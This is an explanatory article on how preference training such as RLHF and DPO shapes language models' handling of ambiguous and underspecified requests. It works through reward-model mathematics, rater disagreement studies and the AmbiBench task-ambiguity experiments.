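# How preference training changes the way language models handle ambiguous and ill-defined instructions

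## What are preference training and ill-defined instructions?

Preference training fine-tunes a language model on judgments of which answers are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. An ill-defined instruction is a request that leaves unclear what the person wants, or that nobody could carry out as written. People often write unclear requests, so the training data contains them, and whoever judges the answers has to decide what the request meant before deciding which answer is better.

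### The base model and its prompts

A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. That objective does not distinguish a question to be answered from a sentence to be continued. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which two models complete the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained with RLHF and other fine-tuning, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

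A language model learns the statistics of language, while its user has a particular goal. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this an objective mismatch in *RLHF Deciphered*. For many tasks, nobody can write the user's goal down as a formula, so the model can't be trained on it directly. The paper's example is a request for something funny.

Before fine-tuned models were common, people worked around the mismatch by adjusting the prompt. A zero-shot prompt gives the model only the task, while a few-shot prompt gives it several worked examples first. In-context learning means picking up a task from such examples without any change to the model's weights. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) cites figures from the original GPT-3 paper showing that examples raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 on TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, from 64.3% to 71.2%. The GPT-3 paper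 left open whether the examples teach the model a new task or help it recognise one from its training.

Base models can be very sensitive to wording when the prompt contains no examples. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested davinci, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model, on zero-shot prompts that ended with the word "Answer". When they deleted that word, the share of outputs they could interpret as answers fell steeply on most of the datasets (they used only 100 samples for this model, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain). Three worked examples made davinci's output much more usable on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging. Examples show both the output format and the task the user has in mind. Vagueness does the most harm in zero-shot prompts because the instruction has to convey both without examples.

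### Demonstrations, then comparisons

Later work started from the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned GPT-3 into a family of models named InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label the data.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had made up themselves, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce those answers. SFT trains a model to imitate answers token by token, and it has no way to mark an answer as bad.

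Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In one OpenAI project, labelers worked through about 33,000 prompts, most of them typed by customers into OpenAI's service. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine model answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the labeler produces many comparisons after reading the prompt once. Other projects have AI models do the judging.

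Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to do their best to infer what the prompt's writer intended, and to skip any prompt where the task was very unclear, so the least clear requests tended to drop out of the data. For the rest, labelers mostly had only a customer's text to judge from, and the researchers acknowledge that labelers may have misread what the user meant. Labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons.

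### The reward model and the Bradley-Terry formula

Forty people cannot score every answer that a model produces during training, so the next step is to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The labelers never gave such numbers. They only put answers in order, and a formula has to connect order to score. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

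$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the answer the labeler rejected, and $r$ the score. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Under this formula, the chance that a labeler prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%.

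Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability above, averaged over all the pairs from a ranking. The scores have no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

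The resulting reward model predicts preferences only roughly. When they split the labelers into five groups and trained on four, the reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other at a similar rate, so there may not have been much more to predict. As Chaudhari and colleagues point out, RLHF also assumes that a user's objective can be expressed as a numerical score on behaviour, and that a neural network can approximate that score. The reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, with no information about the person who wrote the prompt.

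### How RLHF and DPO use the judgments

In the reinforcement learning stage the model receives a prompt, generates an answer, and gets the reward model's score for it. An algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimization (PPO), then shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

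Here, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's own answers. The objective for each answer is its score minus a penalty for making that answer more probable than the starting model did. Averaged over answers, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the starting model, and a small one lets it move further away to increase reward.

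The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy. A model optimized hard enough against it will produce answers that score well but that no labeler would like. The objective also has an exact mathematical solution, so we can work out what it favours when a prompt has several readings. Ouyang and colleagues added another term to InstructGPT's objective, a bonus for continuing to predict ordinary pre-training text, because plain PPO lowered scores on some public benchmarks.

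Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. It also starts from the Bradley-Terry formula, but it replaces the learned score with the log ratio from the KL penalty, which measures how far the model in training has raised an answer's probability above the reference model's. Training then widens the gap in this ratio between the preferred answer and the rejected one. As Türkoğlu explains, DPO generates no new answers during training, so it is simpler to run than PPO, though it needs a preferred and a rejected answer for every training prompt. In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO's summaries had a win rate of about 61% with GPT-4 as judge, against 57% for PPO's, though the wording of the judge's instructions affected the rates.

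In preference training, the signal applies to whole answers. Lambert stresses that it teaches the model which response is better and which to avoid, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only gives the model a text to copy.

Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pre-training. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, while pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests from this ratio that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that prompts could not easily bring out. This is a reasonable guess, but the small amount of computation does not by itself show that the model learned little. If the guess is right, a fine-tuned model may handle vague requests better than its base model just because it is readier to act on what it already understood, without understanding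 the requests any better.

### Five ways an instruction can be defective

"Unclear" covers several different faults, and a model can cope well with one of them and badly with another.

- An ambiguous instruction has two or more distinct readings that call for different answers. "How long is the drive from Portland to Boston?" has one answer from Portland, Maine (about two hours) and another from Portland, Oregon (several days).
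- An underspecified instruction leaves out a detail on which the right answer depends. "How much paint do I need for the bedroom?" is perfectly clear in meaning, but it does not give the size of the room.
- An irrelevant instruction has nothing to do with the task in hand. Someone pastes in a batch of customer reviews to sort into good and bad, and the line above them is a leftover tip about boiling eggs.
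- A misleading instruction describes a different task from the one the user wants. The heading asks for emails in order of date, but the worked examples underneath it sort them by urgency.
- An instruction that is unanswerable as posed has no correct answer in its own terms, because it rests on a false premise or because no available evidence settles it. "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" is one, as he won only one.

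Ambiguous and underspecified instructions are the hardest to tell apart, and people often use the two words interchangeably. A practical test is whether the possibilities can be listed. The question about Portland is ambiguous because there are two likely cities, but a bedroom can be any size, so a request that leaves out the size is underspecified. Context can also change the category. In a conversation about a holiday in Maine, the question about Portland is not ambiguous. Irrelevant and misleading instructions turn up in ordinary use when people reuse old templates. Experimenters also write them on purpose, since a model that performs equally well under a nonsensical instruction was probably not relying on the instruction.

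### Four things a model can do about it

Take the drive to Boston again. A model has four responses open to it.

- It can guess, and reply "about two hours". The interpretation that a model acts on when the instruction leaves the matter open is its default reading.
- It can cover several readings, and give the time from Maine and the time from Oregon.
- It can ask a clarifying question: "Which Portland do you mean?"
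- It can abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer because the request or the evidence does not support one.

No single kind of response suits all five faults. A correct guess requires nothing more from the user, but the user may never notice a wrong one. A model can cover both Portlands with one extra line, but it can't practically cover every possible bedroom, so it would do better to ask for the measurements or give a rule for working out the amount. Asking a question adds another turn, which is annoying if the answer was obvious. For Einstein's second prize, it is more useful to abstain and say why. Models also combine these responses, for instance by guessing and stating the assumption behind the guess.

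Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT could still miss a false premise in an instruction or give a long, hedging answer to a simple question. Making the model more cautious in general would help with the missed premises but make the hedging worse.

### The OpenAI models in the early studies

Much of the early evidence comes from four OpenAI models with confusingly similar names. Ye and colleagues, working from OpenAI's model index for researchers, give this lineage:

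| Model | Starting point | Further training | Reinforcement learning on preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 base model | None | No |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, a base model for text and code | SFT on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers rated 7 out of 7 | No |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | PPO against a reward model | Yes |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Optimisation for chat | Yes |

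Many people at first took text-davinci-002 for an RLHF model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* and Ye and colleagues both describe it as a product of supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly scored samples. Scale AI supplied some of the InstructGPT labelers, but its post refers readers to the same model index that Ye and colleagues use, so the two accounts are not independent. A footnote to OpenAI's announcement is consistent with both. It states that the InstructGPT models in the company's service were trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method" from the one in the paper, though it does not name individual models.

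People shaped text-davinci-002 by selecting the outputs it was trained to imitate. If some of those outputs came from models trained with RLHF, it may also have learned those models' tendencies. But a difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 is not evidence about reinforcement learning, and it doesn't isolate the effect of SFT either, because the two have different base models. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes closest to isolating the effect of RLHF.

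Scale AI's post shortens text-davinci-002 to "davinci-002", a name OpenAI later gave to a different model. In its notice on the general availability of the GPT-4 API, OpenAI announced that this later model would replace the original base model, davinci, on 4 January 2024. Developers had to stop using text-davinci-003 by the same date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo. Researchers who doubt an early result mostly cannot rerun it on the original model.

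### Preference data is only part of current training

Post-training, meaning all training after pre-training, no longer follows InstructGPT's recipe. Lambert divides current post-training into SFT, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last method drops the learned reward model wherever a program can check the answer, as it can for a sum or for code with tests. Türkoğlu reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition through this method alone, with no SFT beforehand and with rules that checked only the accuracy and format of its answers.

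Problems that a program can grade are nearly always well posed, because someone has to decide the right answer in advance. Training on them gives a model a lot of practice at committing to a single answer but very little at noticing that a question has two. If a 2026 model has a habit of guessing, it might come from preference data, from this kind of training, or from the demonstrations the model learned from at the start. Separating these causes requires comparing the same model before and after the preference stage, which outsiders can do only if the developer has released both versions.

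## What does the training reward when a request has several readings?

The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential function of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. An answer that suits only a minority of users has a low average reward, so it loses most of its probability, however good it is for that minority.

### The optimum of the KL-penalised objective

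For a single prompt, and in the same notation as before, the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The distribution that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The proof is short. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. When this expression replaces $r(y)$ in the objective, the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and leave

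$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ depends on the starting model and the rewards, which training does not change. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so $J$ is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives this derivation, and the expression for the reward shows why DPO can use a log ratio in place of a learned score. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for AI agents that act over many steps.

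In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. This posterior is over texts, not over what the user meant, so a model could accurately represent that 40% of users mean the element and still hardly ever write about it.

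Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Training shifts the odds between two answers exponentially with the difference in their rewards, so the odds stay the same if the rewards are equal. An answer's probability never reaches zero unless it started there, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents as a guarantee against collapse onto a few outputs. The guarantee is weak, because a probability can still fall to one in a million.

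### "Tell me about Mercury"

Suppose 60% of the people who type "Tell me about Mercury" mean the planet and 40% mean the element. A user who gets a full answer on the intended subject gives it 1, and a user who gets the other subject gives it 0. Everyone gives 0.7 to a short answer on both and 0.5 to a clarifying question. The average reward is then 0.6 for the planet answer and 0.4 for the element answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula gives these results:

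| Response | Average reward | Before training | After training | After training, if the question earns 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 0.6 | 40% | 51% | 8% |
| Element | 0.4 | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| Short answer on both | 0.7 | 10% | 35% | 6% |
| Clarifying question | 0.5 | 20% | 9% | 85% |

Before training, the planet answer is a third more likely than the element answer. After training, it is about ten times as likely, although only three in five users meant the planet. Average satisfaction rises from 0.53 to 0.61. It rises from 0.57 to 0.80 among users who meant the planet, but falls from 0.47 to 0.34 among those who meant the element.

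The short answer on both has the highest reward but still comes second, because it started at a quarter of the planet answer's probability. An answer that starts out $k$ times less likely than another needs a reward advantage of $\beta \log k$ to become equally likely. The short answer needs about 0.14 but has only 0.1. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 would reverse the order, giving the short answer 63%. At $\beta = 0.02$ it gets 97%, and the element answer's probability falls below one in a million. At $\beta = 0.5$ the penalty is strong enough to keep the element answer at 23%.

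The objective favours the answer with the highest average reward, which isn't always the majority reading. Here it is an answer that serves both groups tolerably. The majority reading comes out ahead at a $\beta$ of 0.1 because the starting model already favoured it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the KL penalty passes on the starting model's bias even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

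The last column of the table changes only the score for the clarifying question. A rater who sees only "Do you mean the planet or the element?" is judging a reply that contains no information about either. If the rater waits until the user has replied and the model has answered, the same question might score 0.9, which is full marks minus a small deduction for the extra turn. The question then gets about 85% of the probability, though it would need a score of only about 0.67 to match the planet answer. The optimisation is the same in both columns, so a model trained this way can stop asking simply because raters judged the question before the user replied. Some training methods do score the later turns of a conversation.

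Some evidence suggests that judges mark clarifying questions down when they see one reply at a time. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a language model score answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B Instruct to underspecified prompts from an existing test set. Answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, and replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. The judge was not a person, but AI judges also supply preference data for training.

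### From satisfaction to votes

The Mercury calculation assumes that the reward model has recovered the users' average satisfaction. But a reward model learns from comparisons, and a comparison records only which answer a rater preferred, not by how much.

Suppose a request has a common reading and a rarer one. Answer A covers only the common reading, and answer B covers both. The 60% of raters who had the common reading in mind value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. The other 40% had the rarer reading in mind, and they value A at 0 and B at 1. If every rater votes for the answer they prefer, A wins by 60 to 40, even though its average value is 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0) and B's is 0.70 (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1).

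A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these votes gives A a lead equal to the logarithm of the vote odds, $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The optimum magnifies this lead, because the trained model's odds are the starting odds multiplied by the vote odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. If A and B start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the vote odds of 1.5 become odds of about 58 to 1. The model then gives A 98% of the time, for an average worth of about 0.37, whereas always giving B would average nearly twice that.

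If the 40% cared very little, so that B was worth 0.1 to them instead of 1, the average for B would drop to 0.34 and A would be the better answer. The votes would be the same in both situations, so no method that uses only the votes could distinguish them, and collecting more votes would not help.

Xiao and colleagues describe a case in which raters split 51 to 49 between two answers. Without any penalty, a model that maximises reward will always give the majority's answer, however small the majority. They call this loss of the minority's choice "preference collapse", and they propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers, so that the optimal model reproduces the raters' split. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, their method reduced the distance between the model's distribution and the one implied by the reward model by 29% and 41%.

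Reproducing the split makes sense for matters of taste, such as Xiao and colleagues' example of choosing between tea and coffee, but it is less helpful for an ambiguous request. A model that randomly answered about the planet 60% of the time and the element 40% of the time would give a user the intended subject in 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always choosing the planet would do better, at 60%. Losing the answers that could have served both groups is the more serious problem.

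### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for the source of such split votes, which is any information that affects a rater's judgment but is not part of the reward model's input. It may be the rater's identity, mood or instructions. When a request is ambiguous, it also includes the meaning the rater had in mind.

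Their example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for poorer students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the information.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*. This is the average probability that an answer wins a comparison against the alternatives, and it corresponds to a voting rule of the same name. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. For two answers, the Borda count amounts to a majority vote. With more than two it can behave differently, as the Mercury example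 shows when raters vote according to the satisfaction scores given earlier:

| Response | Average satisfaction | Average share of votes against the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer on both | 0.7 | 67% |
| Planet | 0.6 | 60% |
| Clarifying question | 0.5 | 33% |
| Element | 0.4 | 40% |

Raters prefer the planet answer to each of the others by 60 to 40. The short answer on both still has the highest Borda count, because every rater prefers it to the clarifying question. The Borda rule can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head contest, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the rule's known failures. Here the result is desirable, because the short answer is also the best on average.

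The clarifying question beats the element answer on average satisfaction but comes last on votes, because it is nobody's first choice and loses every vote to the short answer. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these votes and applying the formula with $\beta$ at 0.1 gives the short answer 69% and the planet answer 31%. The element answer and the question share less than 0.1%, although the question began at 20%. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because scores fitted to votes have a different scale from satisfaction scores, so the same $\beta$ affects them differently. The order of the scores does not depend on $\beta$.

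Votes sometimes recover the order of average satisfaction. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this happens when raters' deviations from each answer's average are independent and follow the same distribution, as they would if raters were merely careless. Ambiguity breaks that condition, because an answer to one reading satisfies some users fully and others not at all, while an answer that covers both satisfies everyone about equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can recover the order in every case from comparisons alone. In a small synthetic test, the options with the highest average value had a value of either twice that average or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. The learned scores followed the Borda count rather than the average.

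Giving less weight to strong preferences can be reasonable because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. When a request is ambiguous, though, a strong preference usually just means that only one answer was on the right subject.

### How much depends on the raters

The example with A and B assumed that the 60% always act on their slight preference, but people often pick almost at random between two answers that seem about equally good. If the 40% always choose B, A wins the overall vote only if the 60% choose it more than five times in six. If A's lead of 0.1 means that they choose it only 62% of the time, A receives about 37% of all votes and loses, which is the right result.

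Raters' hesitation therefore gives some information about how strong their preferences are. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much an alignment method can gain from this information in the worst case. They assume that each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model with his or her own utilities, and that one parameter sets how firmly raters act on differences in utility (written $\beta$, but distinct from the KL coefficient). They compare the best achievable average utility with what the method delivers. Every method they consider must lose some utility in the worst case, and this minimum loss grows with the raters' firmness. For RLHF and DPO, the worst-case loss grows at least twice as fast as that minimum, and it can grow exponentially when the model also has to stay close to its starting distribution. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently,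 the raters' firmness does not limit the loss. These results concern the worst possible mix of users, so they do not show that ordinary training loses this much.

Labelers may also agree with each other more than users do. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to infer what the writer of a prompt most likely meant. If every labeler decides that most people who ask about Mercury mean the planet, and votes that way, the planet answer beats the element answer 100 to 0. The data then don't show that 40% of users meant the element. Asking labelers to judge by their own first reading would have preserved more of the split.

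### How often raters disagree because the task is unclear

Zhang and colleagues looked for this kind of disagreement in two datasets whose prompts came mainly from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each rated by four people, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each rated by three to five. They called a pair *diverging* if raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

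They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, more than one of which could apply to a pair. Task underspecification was a cause in 20% of the MultiPref sample and 22% of the HelpSteer2 sample. This category covers pairs whose two answers address different valid readings of the prompt, so it includes ambiguous requests as well as underspecified ones. One HelpSteer2 prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One answer described itself as a reliable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Differing tastes in length were a more common cause, at 38% and 44%.

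Multiplying the shares suggests that readings clashed in about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of HelpSteer2 pairs. This is a rough estimate, since three of the researchers labelled only 50 fresh examples from each dataset to check the categories, and their agreement was moderate. It also probably understates how many prompts were unclear, because an unclear prompt goes unnoticed when both answers follow the same reading and raters have no clash to disagree about.

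Developers commonly treat disagreement among annotators as noise and keep only the majority's choice. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation that a model could learn. It notes that different groups of people can interpret the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways. Discarding the minority's votes on such a text removes information about what other users might mean.

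Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models score pairs of answers that raters disagree about. They trained several models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and also examined two large ones released in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict combined ratings on a five-point scale scored the two answers 1.57 apart on average when raters agreed on a winner. The average gap was 1.22 when raters disagreed, 1.34 when raters on both sides had strong preferences, and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie.

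If a reward model's scores reflected disagreement among annotators, the gap between the scores of two responses would be smaller when annotators disagreed about which was better than when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues measured how well this gap separates the two kinds of pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. All the reward models they tested that output a single number scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance.

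A reward model that fits a 60-40 vote exactly predicts 60-40, so the Bradley-Terry formula does not explain why reward models strongly favour one response when raters are split. Keeping only the majority's choice turns the vote into 100-0, and a model that fits that exactly will strongly favour one response. But Zhang and colleagues found the same problem when they trained on every rater's label. A likely reason is that a reward model is trained on few votes for any one prompt and has to generalise from other prompts, where the features it relies on, such as length or detail, did predict a clear winner.

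Even a reward model that fits the ratings perfectly cannot use a single score to distinguish an answer that half the raters love and half hate from one that leaves everybody indifferent. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore train the reward model to output a distribution of scores, so that a wide spread points to hidden context. They tried it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The visible text explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in the two halves separately, but 0.53 when they combined the halves without labelling them. Zhang and colleagues' versions of the idea raised the separation score to between 0.58 and 0.65, and most of them were about as good as ordinary reward models at predicting which answer a rater would choose. That is well short of reliable detection, but a developer could use the method to pick out unclear prompts for separate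 treatment.

### What the optimiser adds

A model can treat minority readings badly because the target distribution $\pi^*$ is wrong, or because training never reached $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues stress that these are separate failures. Better raters or a better reward model would correct the target but would not fix a training run that misses it.

Real runs do not stop exactly at the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its start. A run that ends early may keep more of the starting model's spread of readings than the formula predicts. The derivation also assumes the model can set its probabilities for each prompt independently, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit of answering directly, learned on thousands of clear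 questions, could carry over to "Tell me about Mercury" even if no rater saw that prompt.

The optimiser can also favour one reading when the rewards are equal. Suppose a programming task asks for a sorted list without giving the direction, and the automatic test accepts both ascending and descending order. With a KL penalty, equal rewards would leave the odds between the two at their starting value. Without one, every split between them scores equally well on the objective. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in a simplified model that leaves out the KL penalty and treats each type of solution as separate. In this simplified model, the correct solution that starts out most likely ends up with all the probability, because it appears more often in the language model's own samples and so receives more reinforcement,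 which keeps increasing its lead.

When rewards differ, the objective alone is enough to cause the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty as only counteracting that pressure, and as needing careful tuning. In the Mercury example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.05 reduced the element answer from 23% to under 1% with the same users and rewards. A developer who chooses $\beta$ for its effect on overall quality is also deciding, probably without meaning to, how often the model will answer the less common reading.

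## Do preference-trained models infer the intended task better?

In tests from 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's largest models fine-tuned on human feedback were much better than the GPT-3 base model at working out which of two tasks a prompt called for. It is less clear whether preference training was the reason, because the models differed from GPT-3 in several ways and researchers reproduced one of the gains with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. Comparisons that come closer to isolating the preference stage give mixed results. DPO made models much better at explaining what a speaker meant, while an OpenAI model trained with RLHF scored about the same as its supervised predecessor on a yes-or-no test of implied meaning.

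### Sentences that fit two rules

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) introduced AmbiBench, a set of six tasks in which a person or model labels sentences X or Y. Each task has its own rule, based on one feature of the sentence, and the features come in three pairs:

- whether the subject is a human or an animal, and whether the place is indoors or outdoors;
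- whether the sentence mentions a religious or a secular leader, and whether its pronoun is "he" or "she";
- whether the subject is a proper noun, and whether the sentence contains a negation.

Every sentence has both features in its pair, so "The student is in the laboratory" might get its label because a student is human or because a laboratory is indoors.

The first experiment used an instruction, two labelled sentences and a third sentence to label. One complete prompt opens with the instruction "Output 'X' if the sentence contains a reference to a human and 'Y' otherwise" and continues with the three sentences below. The last two columns give the labels that each possible rule would produce:

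| Sentence | Label shown | If the rule is "human" | If the rule is "indoors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The horse is in the woodlands. | Y | Y | Y |
| The student is in the laboratory. | X | X | X |
| The mountain lion is in the film studio. | ? | Y | X |

The two labelled sentences fit both rules, because the animal is outdoors and the human is indoors. The third sentence puts an animal indoors, so the two rules give it different labels, and only the instruction shows that the right one is Y. The redacted instruction specifies only that X is for sentences containing a "[category withheld]". The prompt then favours neither rule, so a guess will be right about half the time.

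Tamkin and colleagues gave each model 720 prompts with informative instructions and 720 with redacted ones. With redacted instructions, people and many of the models scored about 50%. Several base models scored lower because they often answered with something other than X or Y. With informative instructions, people were right every time on five of the six tasks, and text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 did almost as well. All the other models did fairly badly, including the 175-billion-parameter davinci and OpenAI's smaller models fine-tuned on human feedback, so neither size nor fine-tuning was enough alone.

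The human scores rest on very few answers. Each participant saw a single prompt, and only 33 people took the informative version, which is five or six per task. Participants got every redacted negation prompt right, even though they were not told the rule. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation may stand out to people.

### Working out the rule from examples

In a second experiment, the instruction stayed redacted, and each person or model labeled up to twenty sentences, seeing the correct label after each prediction. Tamkin and colleagues recruited 96 people, 16 for each rule. They also calculated the score of a *Bayesian oracle*, an ideal learner that answers at random until the examples rule out one of the two rules, and perfectly after that. Because the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of ruling out the wrong rule. After five examples,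 the wrong rule remains possible only one time in 16, so an ideal learner needs far fewer than twenty.

Text-davinci-002 was the best model and did significantly better than the participants. Text-davinci-003 also beat them. Every model still scored well below the oracle. The researchers warn against calling the result superhuman because the participants were one small sample and may have become tired or distracted over twenty sentences.

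Fine-tuning on human feedback helped greatly at the largest scale but hurt curie, a smaller GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters. The base version of curie also beat the base version of davinci, which is 26 times its size, so some of the gain at the largest scale may reflect davinci's unusually weak starting point. The loss at the smaller scale is not evidence about RLHF, because OpenAI's model index lists the fine-tuned curie, text-curie-001, as trained with the same supervised method as text-davinci-002.

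A model could apply the right rule without being able to name it. After the twenty examples, Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 what the withheld category was. The models sometimes answered correctly when the category was religious leaders or proper nouns, but struggled with the other four categories. A user therefore could not rely on asking one of these models which reading it had adopted.

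### Fine-tuning on 272 ambiguous examples

OpenAI described its fine-tuned models as trained to follow instructions, so it was surprising that they were also better at inferring a rule when the instruction didn't contain one. Tamkin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data, where some of the InstructGPT prompts combined an instruction with worked examples. If some of those instructions were ambiguous, the model would have practiced using the examples to work out what the instruction meant.

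OpenAI had not released the data, so the researchers tested whether such practice would be enough. They fine-tuned davinci on four of the six tasks, with 68 training examples per task, or 272 in all. Each training example was a prompt containing four to twenty labelled sentences. They then tested the model on the remaining pair, whose features it had not seen in fine-tuning, and repeated this until they had held out each pair once.

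The fine-tuned davinci matched text-davinci-002 on all three held-out pairs. It appeared to do better over the first eight sentences, which closed part of the gap to the oracle.

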